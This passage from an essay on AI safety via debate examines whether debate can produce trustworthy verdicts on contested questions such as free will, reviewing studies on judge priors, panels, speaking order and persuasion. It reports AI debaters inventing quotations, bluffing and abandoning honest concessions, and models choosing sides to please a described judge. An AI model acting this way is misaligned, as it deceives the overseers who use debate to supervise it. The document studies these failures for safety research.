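In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose a topic on which people already had strong opinions. They asked 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge specific claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent across 448 debates, but went from 61.4 to 60.0 percent across 448 sessions with a single adviser. They also tested claims about climate change, but only with AI models as judges.

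Both groups gained about seven percentage points in accuracy from debate, but this is weak evidence that debate overcomes prior beliefs. The mainstream group started at 64.2 percent and the sceptics at 62.0 percent, so people's general views on COVID-19 had little effect on how accurately they judged these claims to begin with.

A judge's confidence in the specific answer is more informative. Among people who began with a wrong answer, debate corrected 61.5 percent of those with low confidence, 50 percent of those with moderate confidence and 33.3 percent of those with high confidence. The log-odds sum predicts this pattern, since a confident judge needs more evidence to change sides, although confident people may also differ in other ways. Carro and colleagues also found that less confident judges gained about four percentage points more from debate, but the difference was not statistically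 significant.

People can also start with a belief about the AI itself. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told participants that a model was usually but not always correct. In the first of two studies, 192 people answered questions about law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban, and could consult the model. Half first read the model's arguments for both possible answers.

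Participants shifted toward the answer the model favoured by an average of 1.07 in log-odds when they saw arguments for both sides and 1.60 when they did not, so seeing both sides made them less deferential. In an exploratory analysis, it also made them more accurate when the model was wrong. It did not improve accuracy overall. Across the whole study, participants scored 71 percent, compared with 75 percent for the model alone.

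In the second study, 106 people saw the model's answer and then researched each question online for about twenty minutes. They became more confident in the model's answers even when those answers were wrong. Neither study was a full debate, and Recchia and colleagues say in the published version, *Confirmation Bias* (2026), that their null results apply only to the simple protocols they tested.

All of these experiments used questions with known answers, so the researchers could tell a correction from a mistake. They could not do that in a debate about free will, where they could only count how many people changed their minds.

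The judges also had facts to learn. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when the judge has to revise an existing belief. A debate about free will might therefore greatly shift the view of someone who has never thought about it. A philosopher who has taught the subject for twenty years has probably already heard the main arguments, so I expect the net evidence to be close to zero and the verdict to match the philosopher's prior.

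Researchers could test this without knowing the right answer. They could ask compatibilists and incompatibilists for probabilities before and after the same debate and convert them to log-odds. If the two camps differ only in their priors, the gap between their log-odds should stay the same, as it does in every row of the table. If the gap grows or shrinks, the camps are giving the arguments different weights.

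### Whether a panel of judges helps

UK AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* lists "idiosyncratic priors" among the sources of systematic error in human supervision and asks whether pooling several people's judgments would reduce such errors. The agenda assumes that the quality of an AI system's output has a ground truth that someone could know in theory. But on a deadlocked question, it is hard to say which priors count as errors.

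If judges differ only in their priors, a majority vote gives the middle judge's verdict. Suppose a third judge, who starts at 0.4, joins the two in the table. When the evidence balances, two of the three favour "incompatible", so the panel's verdict matches the majority's starting view. With net evidence of +1, the third judge moves to 0.64 and the panel's verdict switches to "compatible". One extreme judge cannot decide the panel's verdict, but the verdict still depends on which judges are chosen.

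Larger panels make the verdict more predictable. Suppose two-thirds of the philosophers available as judges start out as compatibilists and the evidence is evenly balanced. A single philosopher chosen at random will pick "compatible" 67 percent of the time, a panel of three 74 percent, and a panel of 101 more than 99.9 percent.

This looks like the Condorcet jury theorem, a classic result about voting. As *Who Reviews The Reviewers?* (2022) explains, if each voter is more likely than not to be right, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. But if each voter is even slightly more likely to be wrong, the majority of a large group is almost certain to be wrong. The panel of 101 is nearly always right if compatibilism is true and nearly always wrong if it is false, and one would have to settle the free-will question to know which.

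The theorem also assumes that voters make their mistakes independently. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, gives a formula for how much the error of a vote varies in a panel of K judges:

(1/K) × ε(1 − ε) × [1 + (K − 1)ρ]

Here ε is each judge's error rate and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Adding judges shrinks the variance toward zero if their errors are independent, but has no effect if they always make the same mistakes. In the study's tests of whether an answer was correct, the best panel of three reached 89.61 percent accuracy, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge, because the top models shared most of their mistakes.

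Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) argue, according to Carro and colleagues' summary, that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win and that a diverse jury might reduce that risk. They also predict that a larger jury will not help if its members share a bias.

Carro and colleagues tested several kinds of panel. In human panels, majority voting after a debate raised accuracy from 43.1 to 62.5 percent, and giving confident judges more weight raised it from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Discussing the question after the debate did not measurably improve accuracy.

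Panels of AI models were less successful. Increasing the number of judges from three to seven did not significantly improve accuracy. When all the judges were copies of one model, those in the minority often gave in to the majority, and in panels of three they abandoned correct answers more often than wrong ones (25.8 versus 17.7 percent). Panels of different models showed the reverse pattern, and discussion raised the accuracy of diverse seven-judge panels from 58.3 to 64.3 percent. Those panels also had varied demographic personas, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the models from that of the personas.

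A diverse panel helps on a factual question because people tend to make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. Compatibilists and incompatibilists may not be making such mistakes. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list biased judgment and contested values as separate bottlenecks in human supervision in *AI alignment is a human problem*. Philosophical priors are hard to place in either category, since a realist may see an anti-realist's starting point as a bias while the anti-realist sees it as a reasonable alternative. A panel could at least report how its members voted, since a user would learn more from a vote of 67 to 34 than from the verdict "compatible" alone.

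### When the judge is a language model

A language model that stands in for human judges during training picks up leanings on philosophical questions from its training data and from the people who rated its answers. The same model would judge every round, so even a slight lean toward compatibilism would push the debaters that way thousands of times. If developers trained the judge to predict the verdicts of many different people, it would probably learn which side that group usually favours.

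Developers can measure this lean before any debate. They can ask the judge whether free will is compatible with determinism, repeat the question with different wording and answer order, and record how often it chooses each answer. Carro and colleagues did something similar with their factual statements. Without any instructions about what to believe, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the true statement 85.3 percent of the time before the debate and 79.0 percent afterwards, a statistically insignificant fall. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent.

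The researchers also gave model judges a general belief through the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. Debate moved Claude Sonnet 4 further toward the belief it had been given. Its accuracy rose from 91.4 to 93.4 percent when the belief was true and fell from 13.1 to 8.1 percent when it was false. Gemini 2.5 Pro was easier to correct. When it was given a false belief, debate raised its accuracy from 3.5 to 20.2 percent, though it was still wrong most of the time.

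These results may exaggerate how hard it is to change a model's own beliefs. The prompt told the judge to answer from an assigned perspective and to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so the model may have been acting out a role. Rahman and colleagues got better results when they gave model judges the demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs of their human participants. These judges reached 78.5 percent accuracy after debates where the debaters knew the judge's persona, compared with 70.1 percent for the human judges.

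A few lines of instructions changed Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy after debate from 93 to 8 percent, on questions where the debaters had facts to appeal to. Debaters would have fewer facts to appeal to on free will, so a developer who writes the judge's instructions could decide the verdict without meaning to. The developer could try to prevent this by telling the judge to start at a probability of 0.5, but that wouldn't settle how much weight the judge should give each argument.

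## Whether a perfectly neutral judge would reach a verdict

If a judge's starting beliefs can decide the verdict, one remedy would be a judge with no leaning either way. Nobody can find such a judge, but in *The Problem of Evil*, van Inwagen (2005) imagined a debate before perfectly neutral listeners to test whether the existence of evil disproves the existence of God. He came to think that no well-known argument for a substantive philosophical thesis would persuade them. If he is right, a neutral judge of the free-will debate would remain undecided after hearing both sides.

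### A debate before ideal agnostics

In the imagined debate, Atheist and Theist argue before an audience of agnostics. Everyone present is highly intelligent, rational, well informed and tireless. The agnostics want a correct belief about God and do not care which belief that is. If the debate gives them no good reason to adopt one, they intend to stay agnostic. The debaters address only the agnostics, so each considers only whether the agnostics, not the opponent, will accept a premise.

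Atheist has to convert an audience of agnostics. To stop her, Theist only has to get them to conclude, in this part of the debate, that for all they know one of her premises is false. He doesn't have to show that it is false, or that God exists. Van Inwagen compares this to defending a friend who left her two young children alone at night. The defender might suggest that one of them fell ill and she went out for help because she had no phone. This doesn't prove that she is a good mother, but it is plausible enough to stop a listener from condemning her. A far-fetched story, such as a lawyer's suggestion that the defendant might have an unknown identical twin, would not be enough.

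In a 2006 book of the same title, van Inwagen turned this set-up into a general test. As Hu describes the test in *Must a Successful Argument Convert an Ideal Audience?*, an argument for a claim succeeds if someone could use it to convert ideal agnostics about that claim while an ideal opponent does everything possible to prevent it. Both sides have unlimited time and enormous patience, and evaluate arguments honestly. For free will, a compatibilist would try to convert people with no leaning on the question while an incompatibilist raised objections, and then the two would swap roles.

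Van Inwagen considered requiring an argument to convert the opponent instead, but thought this far too demanding because he doubted that any argument for a substantive philosophical conclusion could win over a determined opponent, however rational. Fischer and Tognazzini (2007) agree in *Exploring Evil and Philosophical Failure*. They note that people in the free-will debate often answer a compatibilist's argument by saying that an incompatibilist would reject one of its premises. If that were enough, nobody could make progress on a contested question. An incompatibilist arguing before neutral agnostics has to give them a reason to doubt the premise.

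They are also puzzled that van Inwagen rejects the stricter tests because no philosophical argument could pass them, yet believes that no argument for a substantive thesis passes his own test either. Perhaps he thinks his test sets the right standard and philosophers have failed to meet it. But in that case, it is less interesting to learn that any particular argument has failed.

### From disagreement to agnosticism

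Van Inwagen cannot run the ideal debate, so he infers its result from what real philosophers believe. As Hu and others report it, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Philosophers have tested the well-known arguments under conditions close enough to those of an ideal debate.
2. If one of these arguments could convert ideal agnostics to a substantive thesis, philosophers would very probably agree on that thesis more widely than they now agree on any substantive thesis.
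3. Philosophers have not converged on any substantive thesis to that degree.
4. So probably none of the well-known arguments would convert ideal agnostics.

If this holds for the arguments on both sides of the free-will question, the audience will be as agnostic after the debate as before it. But this conclusion covers only well-known arguments. A very capable AI debater might find a new one, and the track record of the old arguments is only indirect evidence about whether it could.

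The third step depends on what counts as substantive. Van Inwagen's examples include the thesis that free will is incompatible with determinism. He allows that philosophers may have established minor theses, such as that knowledge is more than justified true belief. Ballantyne (2013), in *Knockdown Arguments*, sees no reason to call that thesis minor, since by the usual account philosophers had believed the opposite from Plato until 1963. If he is right, philosophy has established at least one substantive thesis, but the main question about free will is still open.

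The second step is more doubtful, because most real philosophers are not neutral. Van Inwagen thinks determined opponents can resist any argument, so an argument might convert every ideal agnostic without changing the minds of today's compatibilists and incompatibilists. He could reply that students without a settled view eventually replace today's philosophers, so an argument that persuades neutral people should gain supporters over generations. Support for compatibilism rose only slightly between the 2009 and 2020 surveys, which fits his view. But eleven years is a short test, and students hear the arguments from teachers who have already taken a side.

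Ballantyne also questions whether good arguments lead to agreement, for different reasons. He defines a knockdown argument, roughly, as one that a person would be strongly irrational to reject if they understood it and had no reason to doubt that they did. Even such an argument might not produce agreement, because philosophical arguments are easy to misunderstand, fewer people have worked on them than on scientific ones, and it is unclear whether philosophers are experts on which substantive theses are true. Ballantyne concludes that we should suspend judgment on whether knockdown arguments would have led to agreement.

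This also weakens van Inwagen's second step. A knockdown argument would convert ideal agnostics, so if even a knockdown argument might leave real philosophers divided, their division is poor evidence that no argument would convert an ideal audience. Kelly and McGrath (2017), in *Are There any Successful Philosophical Arguments?*, likewise argue that actual disagreement would not be a good reason to declare every argument a failure, even if van Inwagen's test were correct. Misunderstanding is a less convincing explanation for disagreement about free will than about most topics, though, because so many able people have spent their careers on the same few arguments.

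Ballantyne also argues that facts from other fields can settle some philosophical questions. Historians know that the pianist Oscar Peterson was born in 1925, so the world did not begin five minutes ago. It is hard to see how such facts could settle the question of free will. Physicists might one day establish whether determinism is true, but that would not show whether free will is compatible with it.

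### How much evidence it takes to convert an agnostic

Hanna (2014), in *Philosophical success*, points out that van Inwagen never says how strong an argument has to be before the agnostics should believe its conclusion. Van Inwagen sometimes compares them to a criminal jury, which suggests proof beyond reasonable doubt, but elsewhere he asks only whether a claim is probably false. Hanna borrows two weaker standards from the law. The "preponderance of the evidence" standard requires the conclusion to be more likely true than not, and the "clear and convincing" standard requires it to be substantially more likely.

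Hanna is undecided between these two standards, but he thinks proof beyond reasonable doubt is too demanding. A criminal jury needs a strict standard because it also decides whether to hold someone liable, while the agnostics only decide what to believe. The strict standard also undermines itself, because any argument for applying it to philosophy will almost certainly be open to reasonable doubt.

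Even with a perfectly neutral judge, whoever sets the threshold can determine whether a debate ends in a verdict. In the invented three-round debate, the net evidence for "compatible" was +1 in log-odds, which moves a neutral judge from a probability of 0.5 to 0.73. The judge reaches a verdict of "compatible" if any probability above 0.5 is enough, but stays agnostic if "substantially more likely" means at least 0.75. If proof beyond reasonable doubt means 0.95, a verdict would require net evidence of about 2.9.

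Fischer and Tognazzini suggest counting an argument as at least partly successful if it makes a neutral agnostic more inclined to accept its conclusion. Van Inwagen had considered something similar. He was willing to call an argument a success if it failed to turn agnostics into atheists but persuaded them that God's existence is very improbable. However, he thought that if the argument from evil could not make agnostics into atheists, it could not persuade them of this either. Fischer and Tognazzini reply that a much smaller shift could count. If a judge moved from 0.5 to 0.73, that would be such a shift, but a user would never learn of it if the judge reported only that it was unconvinced.

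Real philosophers may be closer to this middle position than they appear from the headline figures. Hanna finds that in the 2009 survey, 34.8 percent of the philosophers accepted compatibilism and another 24.3 percent only leaned toward it. He suggests that some who lean toward a view might give it a fairly low probability if asked.

### Agnostics who disagree with one another

Van Inwagen assumes that every member of the ideal audience will react the same way, whether by accepting the claim, rejecting it or staying agnostic. Hanna objects that the members could have different intuitions, meaning that different premises could seem true to them. Ideal conditions remove bias and incompetence, but differences in intuition may also have other sources.

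Two hypothetical judges both started at 0.5 on compatibilism, but they found different premises plausible and ended at 0.11 and 0.89. Neither stayed agnostic, even though both were neutral on the question and reasoned correctly.

An argument can therefore fail to convert the audience in two ways. It may leave everyone agnostic, or the debate may lead some members to one side and some to the other. Van Inwagen concludes that the audience stays agnostic, but the evidence from real philosophers fits a split better, since very few of those surveyed in 2020 were agnostic or undecided about free will. He can't easily dismiss this evidence by saying that real philosophers are a poor guide to ideal ones, because his own argument relies on real debates being close enough to the ideal.

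Hanna proposes replacing van Inwagen's test with one on which an argument succeeds if *enough* of the ideal audience would conclude that it meets the appropriate standard of evidence. That standard is the weakest one that would allow the argument to give people knowledge of its conclusion, supposing the conclusion is true. He rejects unanimity as too strict but does not say how many people are enough. If all philosophers knew the arguments for a thesis and 70 percent accepted it, he would not take the other 30 percent's dissent as proof that the arguments had failed.

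This criterion is easier to meet, and it probably better describes how philosophers treat arguments they admire. But it does not give a debate designer a verdict on free will. If an argument only has to persuade a modest share of the audience, arguments for "compatible" and "incompatible" could both succeed.

In *Three Consequences of van Inwagen's Account of Philosophical Success*, Alexander accepts for the sake of argument that the agnostics would stay agnostic, and asks what follows for everyone else. Most people with a view on free will had none before they heard the arguments. If they had been ideally rational then, and had listened to ideal advocates for both sides, they would have remained agnostic. People should try to be ideally rational, so they should have remained agnostic, and should be agnostic for as long as the question has ideal defenders on both sides.

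Alexander finds this result unacceptable and takes it as a reason to doubt van Inwagen's account. Van Inwagen himself still holds some controversial philosophical beliefs. Hanna quotes him as saying that he is justified in them and reports his suggestion that some people have an insight into an issue that others lack. Someone could also accept Alexander's conclusion and become an agnostic. Whether they should depends on whether disagreement among experts obliges a person to suspend judgment, which is itself disputed.

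Alexander also worries about how the advocates could justify their own views. Suppose Norma is an ideal nominalist, someone who denies that there are universals, such as a single redness shared by all red things. If she had an argument good enough to justify her view, she could use it to convert the agnostics. Since she can't, she must hold the view for some reason she can't convey as an argument. AI debaters avoid this puzzle because they don't have to believe the answers they defend. But if Norma can rationally rely on how things seem to her, the agnostics presumably can too, which makes it more likely that they would split.

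### Whether an ideal agnostic is possible

Kelly and McGrath question whether van Inwagen's audience of ideal agnostics makes sense. In Hu's reconstruction, their objection starts with an obviously valid argument from a few generally known facts to a substantive philosophical conclusion. If any philosophical argument is a success, this one is. But an ideally rational person would know those facts and see what follows from them, and so would believe the conclusion before hearing the argument. That leaves no ideal agnostics to convert, so the argument fails van Inwagen's test. Supposing that the audience doesn't know the facts would not help, because then the argument might not persuade them.

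Hu answers that a person who is perfect at seeing what follows from two facts can still never think to put them together. Someone may know that flowers are plants' reproductive structures and that people send flowers to graves, but never have had the thought that people send reproductive structures to graves. Kelly and McGrath could respond that a tireless agnostic would work through every small combination of known facts. Hu therefore adds that the agnostics have unlimited time only once the debate begins.

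He admits that this makes them less ideal, and the extra condition does look ad hoc. It is still a reasonable fix, and it also describes the kind of judge AI debate is meant for, one who can check a step when a debater points it out but would not have found it alone.

Under this repair, the agnostics are neutral only about the question under debate and must bring many other beliefs to it. Van Inwagen says they come from "our time and our culture" and hold the beliefs widely accepted there. He grants that an argument for infinite space might have convinced an eighteenth-century audience and yet fail today. Even a unanimous verdict from ideal agnostics could therefore be false. Ballantyne makes the same point about knockdown arguments. Nineteenth-century physicists plausibly had such arguments for the ether, a medium that was supposed to carry light but does not exist.

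### What an AI debate could copy

AI debate can meet many of the conditions of the ideal debate. The debaters address a judge rather than each other, and sufficiently capable models could be more skilled and patient than any human advocate. It is easy to give the debaters more time. Human judges have less of it, although a model acting as judge could read far longer exchanges.

The honesty of van Inwagen's debaters is harder to reproduce in AI debate. He stipulates that they evaluate arguments dispassionately, whereas AI debaters learn to do whatever wins. Kenton and colleagues told a critic to be an honest broker, but by the end of training it had largely stopped conceding.

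A developer could look for judges with no opinion on free will, or tell a model to start at 0.5. But this neutrality depends on how one divides the possibilities. A judge who treats "compatible" and "incompatible" as equally likely starts compatibilism at 0.5. A judge who gives equal weight to compatibilism, libertarianism and the view that there is no free will starts it at one third. If the net evidence for compatibilism is +0.5, the first judge ends at 0.62 and the second at 0.45, so they return opposite verdicts. Fischer and Tognazzini raise a related problem. If a claim is fairly probable to begin with, a weak argument would look impressive when tested on someone who started at 0.5 for no good reason.

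No developer could supply a judge that is neutral about what counts as a reason. An argument has weight only if the judge thinks its premises bear on the answer. A judge with no views about that would give every argument zero weight, so it would stay agnostic after any debate, whether about free will or about how many primes there are.

A usable judge must therefore have some views about evidence, and on free will those views are a large part of the dispute. Suppose a judge has no intuition about whether a free person must be the ultimate source of their actions. The debaters can offer further premises, but a judge with no intuitions about those either will stay near 0.5, as van Inwagen predicts. If the judge has an intuition, it may well reach a verdict, but another equally neutral judge may reach the opposite one.

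Van Inwagen's agnostics can also remain undecided, whereas the judge in the original AI debate protocol must name a winner. If the only permitted answers are "compatible" and "incompatible", and the arguments lead the judge to assign each a probability of exactly 0.5, something other than the strength of the arguments will have to break the tie.

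## Verdicts fixed by speaking order, chance and persuasive skill

Suppose a debate about free will leaves the judge at exactly 0.5, and the rules allow only the verdicts "compatible" and "incompatible". In Kovařík and Carey's model, a random draw then decides the verdict. Someone who assigned the sides and ran this debate twenty times would get a mix of verdicts, and could see from this that the judge had no preference.

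If the debaters instead choose their own answers, every expected payoff is zero, so every pair of strategies is an equilibrium and training doesn't favour either answer. The system may keep whichever answer it favoured before training or drift to the other by chance. A user could therefore see "compatible" every time, even though that answer has no advantage over the other in debate.

### The advantage of speaking last

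Exact ties are probably rare. Speaking order is a more common source of arbitrary verdicts, because the last speaker can make a bold claim that the opponent has no chance to answer.

In a feature debate, we can calculate how much a debater gains by speaking last. Suppose the judge's belief ends at 0.7 if the debater with the higher answer speaks last, and at 0.4 if the debater with the lower answer does. The debaters answer 0.65 and 0.45. If the debater who answered 0.65 speaks last, the belief ends 0.05 from its own answer and 0.25 from its opponent's, so the debater gains 0.20. The debater who answered 0.45 also gains 0.20 if it speaks last. Corollary 11 generalises this result. When both answers lie between the two extreme beliefs, the last speaker gains the distance between the answers, |a₁ − a₂|.

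Choosing the speaking order at random makes these gains cancel on average, so Kovařík and Carey do not treat the unfairness itself as a direct concern. But the order drawn still determines who wins any single debate, and here it determines whether the user hears 0.65, which favours compatibilism, or 0.45, which does not.

If the designer fixes the order instead, chance enters through the debaters' strategies. The second speaker does best by tossing a coin to choose between 0.4 and 0.7, because the first speaker could copy any answer it could predict. The second speaker wins with either answer, so even when both debaters play perfectly, the outcome is 0.4 half the time and 0.7 the other half.

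Kovařík and Carey treat the last speaker's advantage as a warning sign. If reversing the order significantly changes the payoffs, they write, the debate is probably far from truth-promoting, because every answer between the two extremes is optimal when the order is random. Even if the truth were 0.55, exactly midway between extremes of 0.4 and 0.7, a debater could give either extreme without loss, and the outcome could be wrong by 0.15. Anyone can run a debate in both orders, even on a question like free will, where nobody can measure the error of a verdict.

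Passing this test is much weaker evidence. When a claim depends on more conditions than the honest debater has time to show, the judge rejects it regardless of who speaks last. Order also makes no difference when the arguments are independent pieces of evidence, but the judge's prior can still determine the verdict.

Real debates might also favour whoever speaks first, which Kovařík and Carey attribute to anchoring and framing. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) describes debates on abortion, climate change and gun violence between three language models, playing a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral participant, in all six speaking orders. In the early rounds, the attitudes of all three leaned further right when the Republican opened and further left when the Democrat did. By the closing remarks, the attitudes tended to be the same whoever had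 opened. The experiment tracked the debaters' attitudes and had no separate judge, but it suggests that cutting a debate short could give the opening speaker more influence.

### A judge who follows the latest argument

The last speaker's advantage is greatest when every argument surprises the judge. Kovařík and Carey construct such a debate about whether an odd number of features have the value 1. Suppose there are ten features, all with the value 1, but the judge gives each a 1 percent chance of having that value. The judge starts out 9 percent confident that the number is odd. Revealing one feature raises this to 92 percent, revealing a second lowers it to 7 percent, and revealing a third raises it to 93 percent.

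The judge changes its mind at every stage and is confident each time. The last speaker can therefore choose the verdict, either by revealing another of these features to change the judge's mind or by mentioning something irrelevant to leave it unchanged.

The judge has applied Bayes' rule correctly throughout, but it keeps expecting no more surprises. A judge that thought each feature equally likely to be 0 or 1 would stay at 0.5 until it had seen all ten. The same arguments can therefore keep changing one judge's verdict and leave another permanently undecided.

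A newcomer to the free-will debate might change sides with each reply. The compatibilist brings up Frankfurt's cases, the incompatibilist responds that free will requires being the true source of one's action, and the compatibilist says that nobody could be the source of their own character, whether or not determinism is true. If each reply is new and seems decisive, the newcomer will side with whoever spoke last, and one more turn would reverse the verdict. A philosopher who already knows the replies will hardly move. A developer could tell these judges apart by recording their beliefs after every statement instead of only at the end.

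### An experiment on questions without correct answers

Most debate experiments use questions with known answers. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) instead uses moral dilemmas and contested opinion questions. One question is whether a doctor should perform a life-saving operation that the patient's insurance will not cover, and another is whether artificial general intelligence is a threat to humanity.

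The debaters were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, with the less capable Claude 3.5 Haiku as judge. The researchers asked each debater 300 questions, five times each, and took its most common answer to each question as its belief. They then reworded the questions and kept only the 145 on which every model stayed consistent.

This selection removed the questions on which the models wavered, and many that remained are not very divisive. One is whether a personal trainer should claim certifications they don't have. None of the questions has an official answer to score against, but few are deadlocked the way free will is.

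Each debater made three statements of about 200 words. In sequential debates, the second speaker read the first speaker's latest statement before replying. In simultaneous debates, neither debater saw the other's statement for that round before writing, and the judge read each transcript in both orders. Every model debated every other model, for a total of 12 debates per question in each format.

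Speaking second was a clear advantage in the sequential format. Each pair of models held 290 such debates, so an unbiased judge would have picked the second speaker about 145 times, and rarely more than 162. In five of the six pairings, the second speaker won far more often than chance could explain. The exception was o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash, where o3 won 76 percent of the time. A debater that strong probably wins from either position, so speaking order would make little difference.

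Part of this advantage may have come from the side the second speaker had to defend. The opening speaker chose a side after reading a description of the judge, which the researchers had written to clash with that model's own belief, and the second speaker got the other side. Openers often chose the side the described judge would like, but the real judge had no such personality and had instructions to stay objective. The second speaker therefore often defended what the opener actually believed, and a judge trained in a similar way may have believed it too. Having the models take turns opening would not fix this if both chose to please the described judge.

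The last word may well have helped too, as the theory predicts, but the experiment cannot show how much. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by the same team, avoided the sequential format because of this result. It used simultaneous debates and swapped the order of the arguments.

When choosing sides, the models rarely abandoned their earlier beliefs unless they were given a description of the judge. They then did so much more often, both in debates and when advising the judge without an opponent (p < 0.0001). Carro and colleagues had not trained them to do this, and told them only that the goal was to convince the judge. A debater that learns its judge is an incompatibilist might choose "incompatible" before anyone has made an argument.

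Speaking order did not decide most verdicts. Across the 12 sequential debates on a question, the judge chose the same side 85.9 percent of the time on average, compared with about 61 percent expected from coin tosses. In the simultaneous format, the figure was 84.5 percent, compared with about 58 percent for coin tosses. The question predicted the verdict much better than who was debating did. Carro and colleagues suggest that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial role, though on some questions one side may simply have had better arguments.

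### Whether a persuasive debater is arguing for the truth

Carro and colleagues measured the persuasiveness of four models with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which a lead of 200 points means winning about 76 percent of the time. In simultaneous debates, o3 scored 111, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 13, GPT-4o scored −35 and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored −88. When the researchers rated each model separately for arguing the side it believed and the side it did not, all four were more persuasive on the side they believed.

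In sequential debates, Claude Sonnet 4's overall rating was about 100 points below o3's. But when each model argued for its own beliefs, their ratings were nearly identical, so most of the gap came from debates where Claude had to argue against what it believed.

Carro and colleagues take this as support for the central claim behind debate, that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They use "lying" to mean defending something one believes to be false, even if it is true. On that definition, the result may show that insincere debaters are at a disadvantage, but it does not yet show that false answers are.

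A model's beliefs come from its training. If a developer trained one copy of a model to believe compatibilism and another to believe incompatibilism, and each then argued better for its own view, at least one copy would be more persuasive when defending a falsehood, because the two views contradict each other. The advantage would come from the training, so it would not be evidence about free will.

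A model's conviction is much weaker evidence about free will than about chemistry. Training usually makes a model's beliefs more accurate, which is a good reason to trust its conviction about chemistry, where the training data contain the results of many experiments. The data on free will mostly contain philosophers disagreeing.

The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, may also have tended to share the debaters' moral views. The debaters would then have won more often when arguing sincerely even if their arguments were no better. Carro and colleagues did not measure the judge's beliefs before the debates. Researchers could separate the effect of the judge's beliefs from that of sincerity by choosing judges who disagree with the debaters. If the debaters still did better when arguing sincerely, their sincerity would be helping them.

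Another comparison gives more reason to distrust the arguments themselves. GPT-5-chat read pairs of arguments that the same model had written for opposite sides of a question. It rated the arguments that went against the model's beliefs as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence (p < 0.0001 for each). It found the sincere arguments slightly less aggressive, choosing the insincere one as the less aggressive of the two 46.4 percent of the time.

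The debaters therefore won more often with arguments that another model considered worse. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes more effort and produces more elaborate arguments, though they doubt how far this idea from human psychology applies to AI. The two results also come from different judges, one that chose a winner and another that compared individual arguments. A developer should not assume that the winning side had the clearer or better-supported case.

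If sincerity does help a debater, both debaters in self-play will argue better for the same side, because they are copies of one model and share its beliefs. Even a small advantage of this kind is enough to make every opening answer the same, as with the judge who preferred "compatible" 52 percent of the time.

### What skilled debaters learn to exploit

A stronger debater can win from the weaker position, as o3 did against Gemini 2.0 Flash. Kovařík and Carey expect this to happen in general. They also expect a losing debater to complicate the argument, as losing Go players do, in the hope that confusion will change the result. Self-play removes the gap in skill between the debaters but not the judge's weaknesses, some of which may favour one answer over another.

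Rhetorical techniques can sway human judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to read a debate about a detective story and name the culprit. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to repeat an early framing of the case, add length, use jargon or include fallacies. They applied each technique sometimes to the side accusing the real culprit and sometimes to the side accusing an innocent suspect. On average, the techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them.

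The estimate's 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 2.9 to 14.2 points, and no single technique had a statistically significant effect. Liu and colleagues also kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so ordinary uses of the same techniques may be less effective. But the shift occurred even though readers had a known set of facts and earned a bonus for naming the right culprit. Even a 3-point shift would overturn a 52 percent preference about free will.

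Training can produce persuasive techniques that nobody programmed. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments on mathematics, the critic learned to win by writing at length, until the researchers limited its word count. They then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and keeping its responses under fifty words. The critic began to bluff, inventing quotations and falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem, and it easily swayed the judge. When the researchers let the solver reply, it used bold type, capital letters and accusations, but its reply also restored most of the lost accuracy, so an exchange can be useful even when both sides use manipulative tactics.

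In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to train the critic. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but improved only slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the correct verdict. They suggest that the judge may have been too inconsistent to learn from, or too hard to persuade.

Tricks may also carry over from one subject to another. When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of their data, the ability to convince the judge transferred to new problems more easily than the ability to solve them. They attribute this to the judge making similar mistakes on every question, whereas each mathematical problem needs its own skills. A debater could therefore learn to exploit a judge on other topics and use the same methods on free will, where the judge has no final answer to check. Kenton and colleagues caution that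 tasks involving value judgments may behave differently from mathematics.

The word limit on the critic could force it to leave out the detail needed to explain a subtle error. This problem could be worse in philosophy. An incompatibilist might need several paragraphs to explain what it means to be the source of an action, while a compatibilist can say in a sentence that free people act on their own reasons. Giving both debaters the same word limit could therefore favour the answer that is easier to state.

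Research on AI persuasion also suggests that volume matters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several groups of human persuaders across 18,978 text conversations. In the first experiment, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation. The models moved ratings 4.6 points further than 56 elite competitive debaters, who included four world champions. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human.

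This advantage disappeared when the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length. It then made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters given extra coaching. Across 13 experimental conditions, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 percent. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that the other side had lied or made things up.

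These conversations had only one persuader, so nobody was there to correct false claims. In a debate, the opponent would produce claims just as quickly. A debate about free will also involves fewer checkable facts than one about public policy. But Hackenburg and colleagues mention that making more claims may raise the chance that a person hears the argument they are most receptive to, and this could also happen with philosophical premises.

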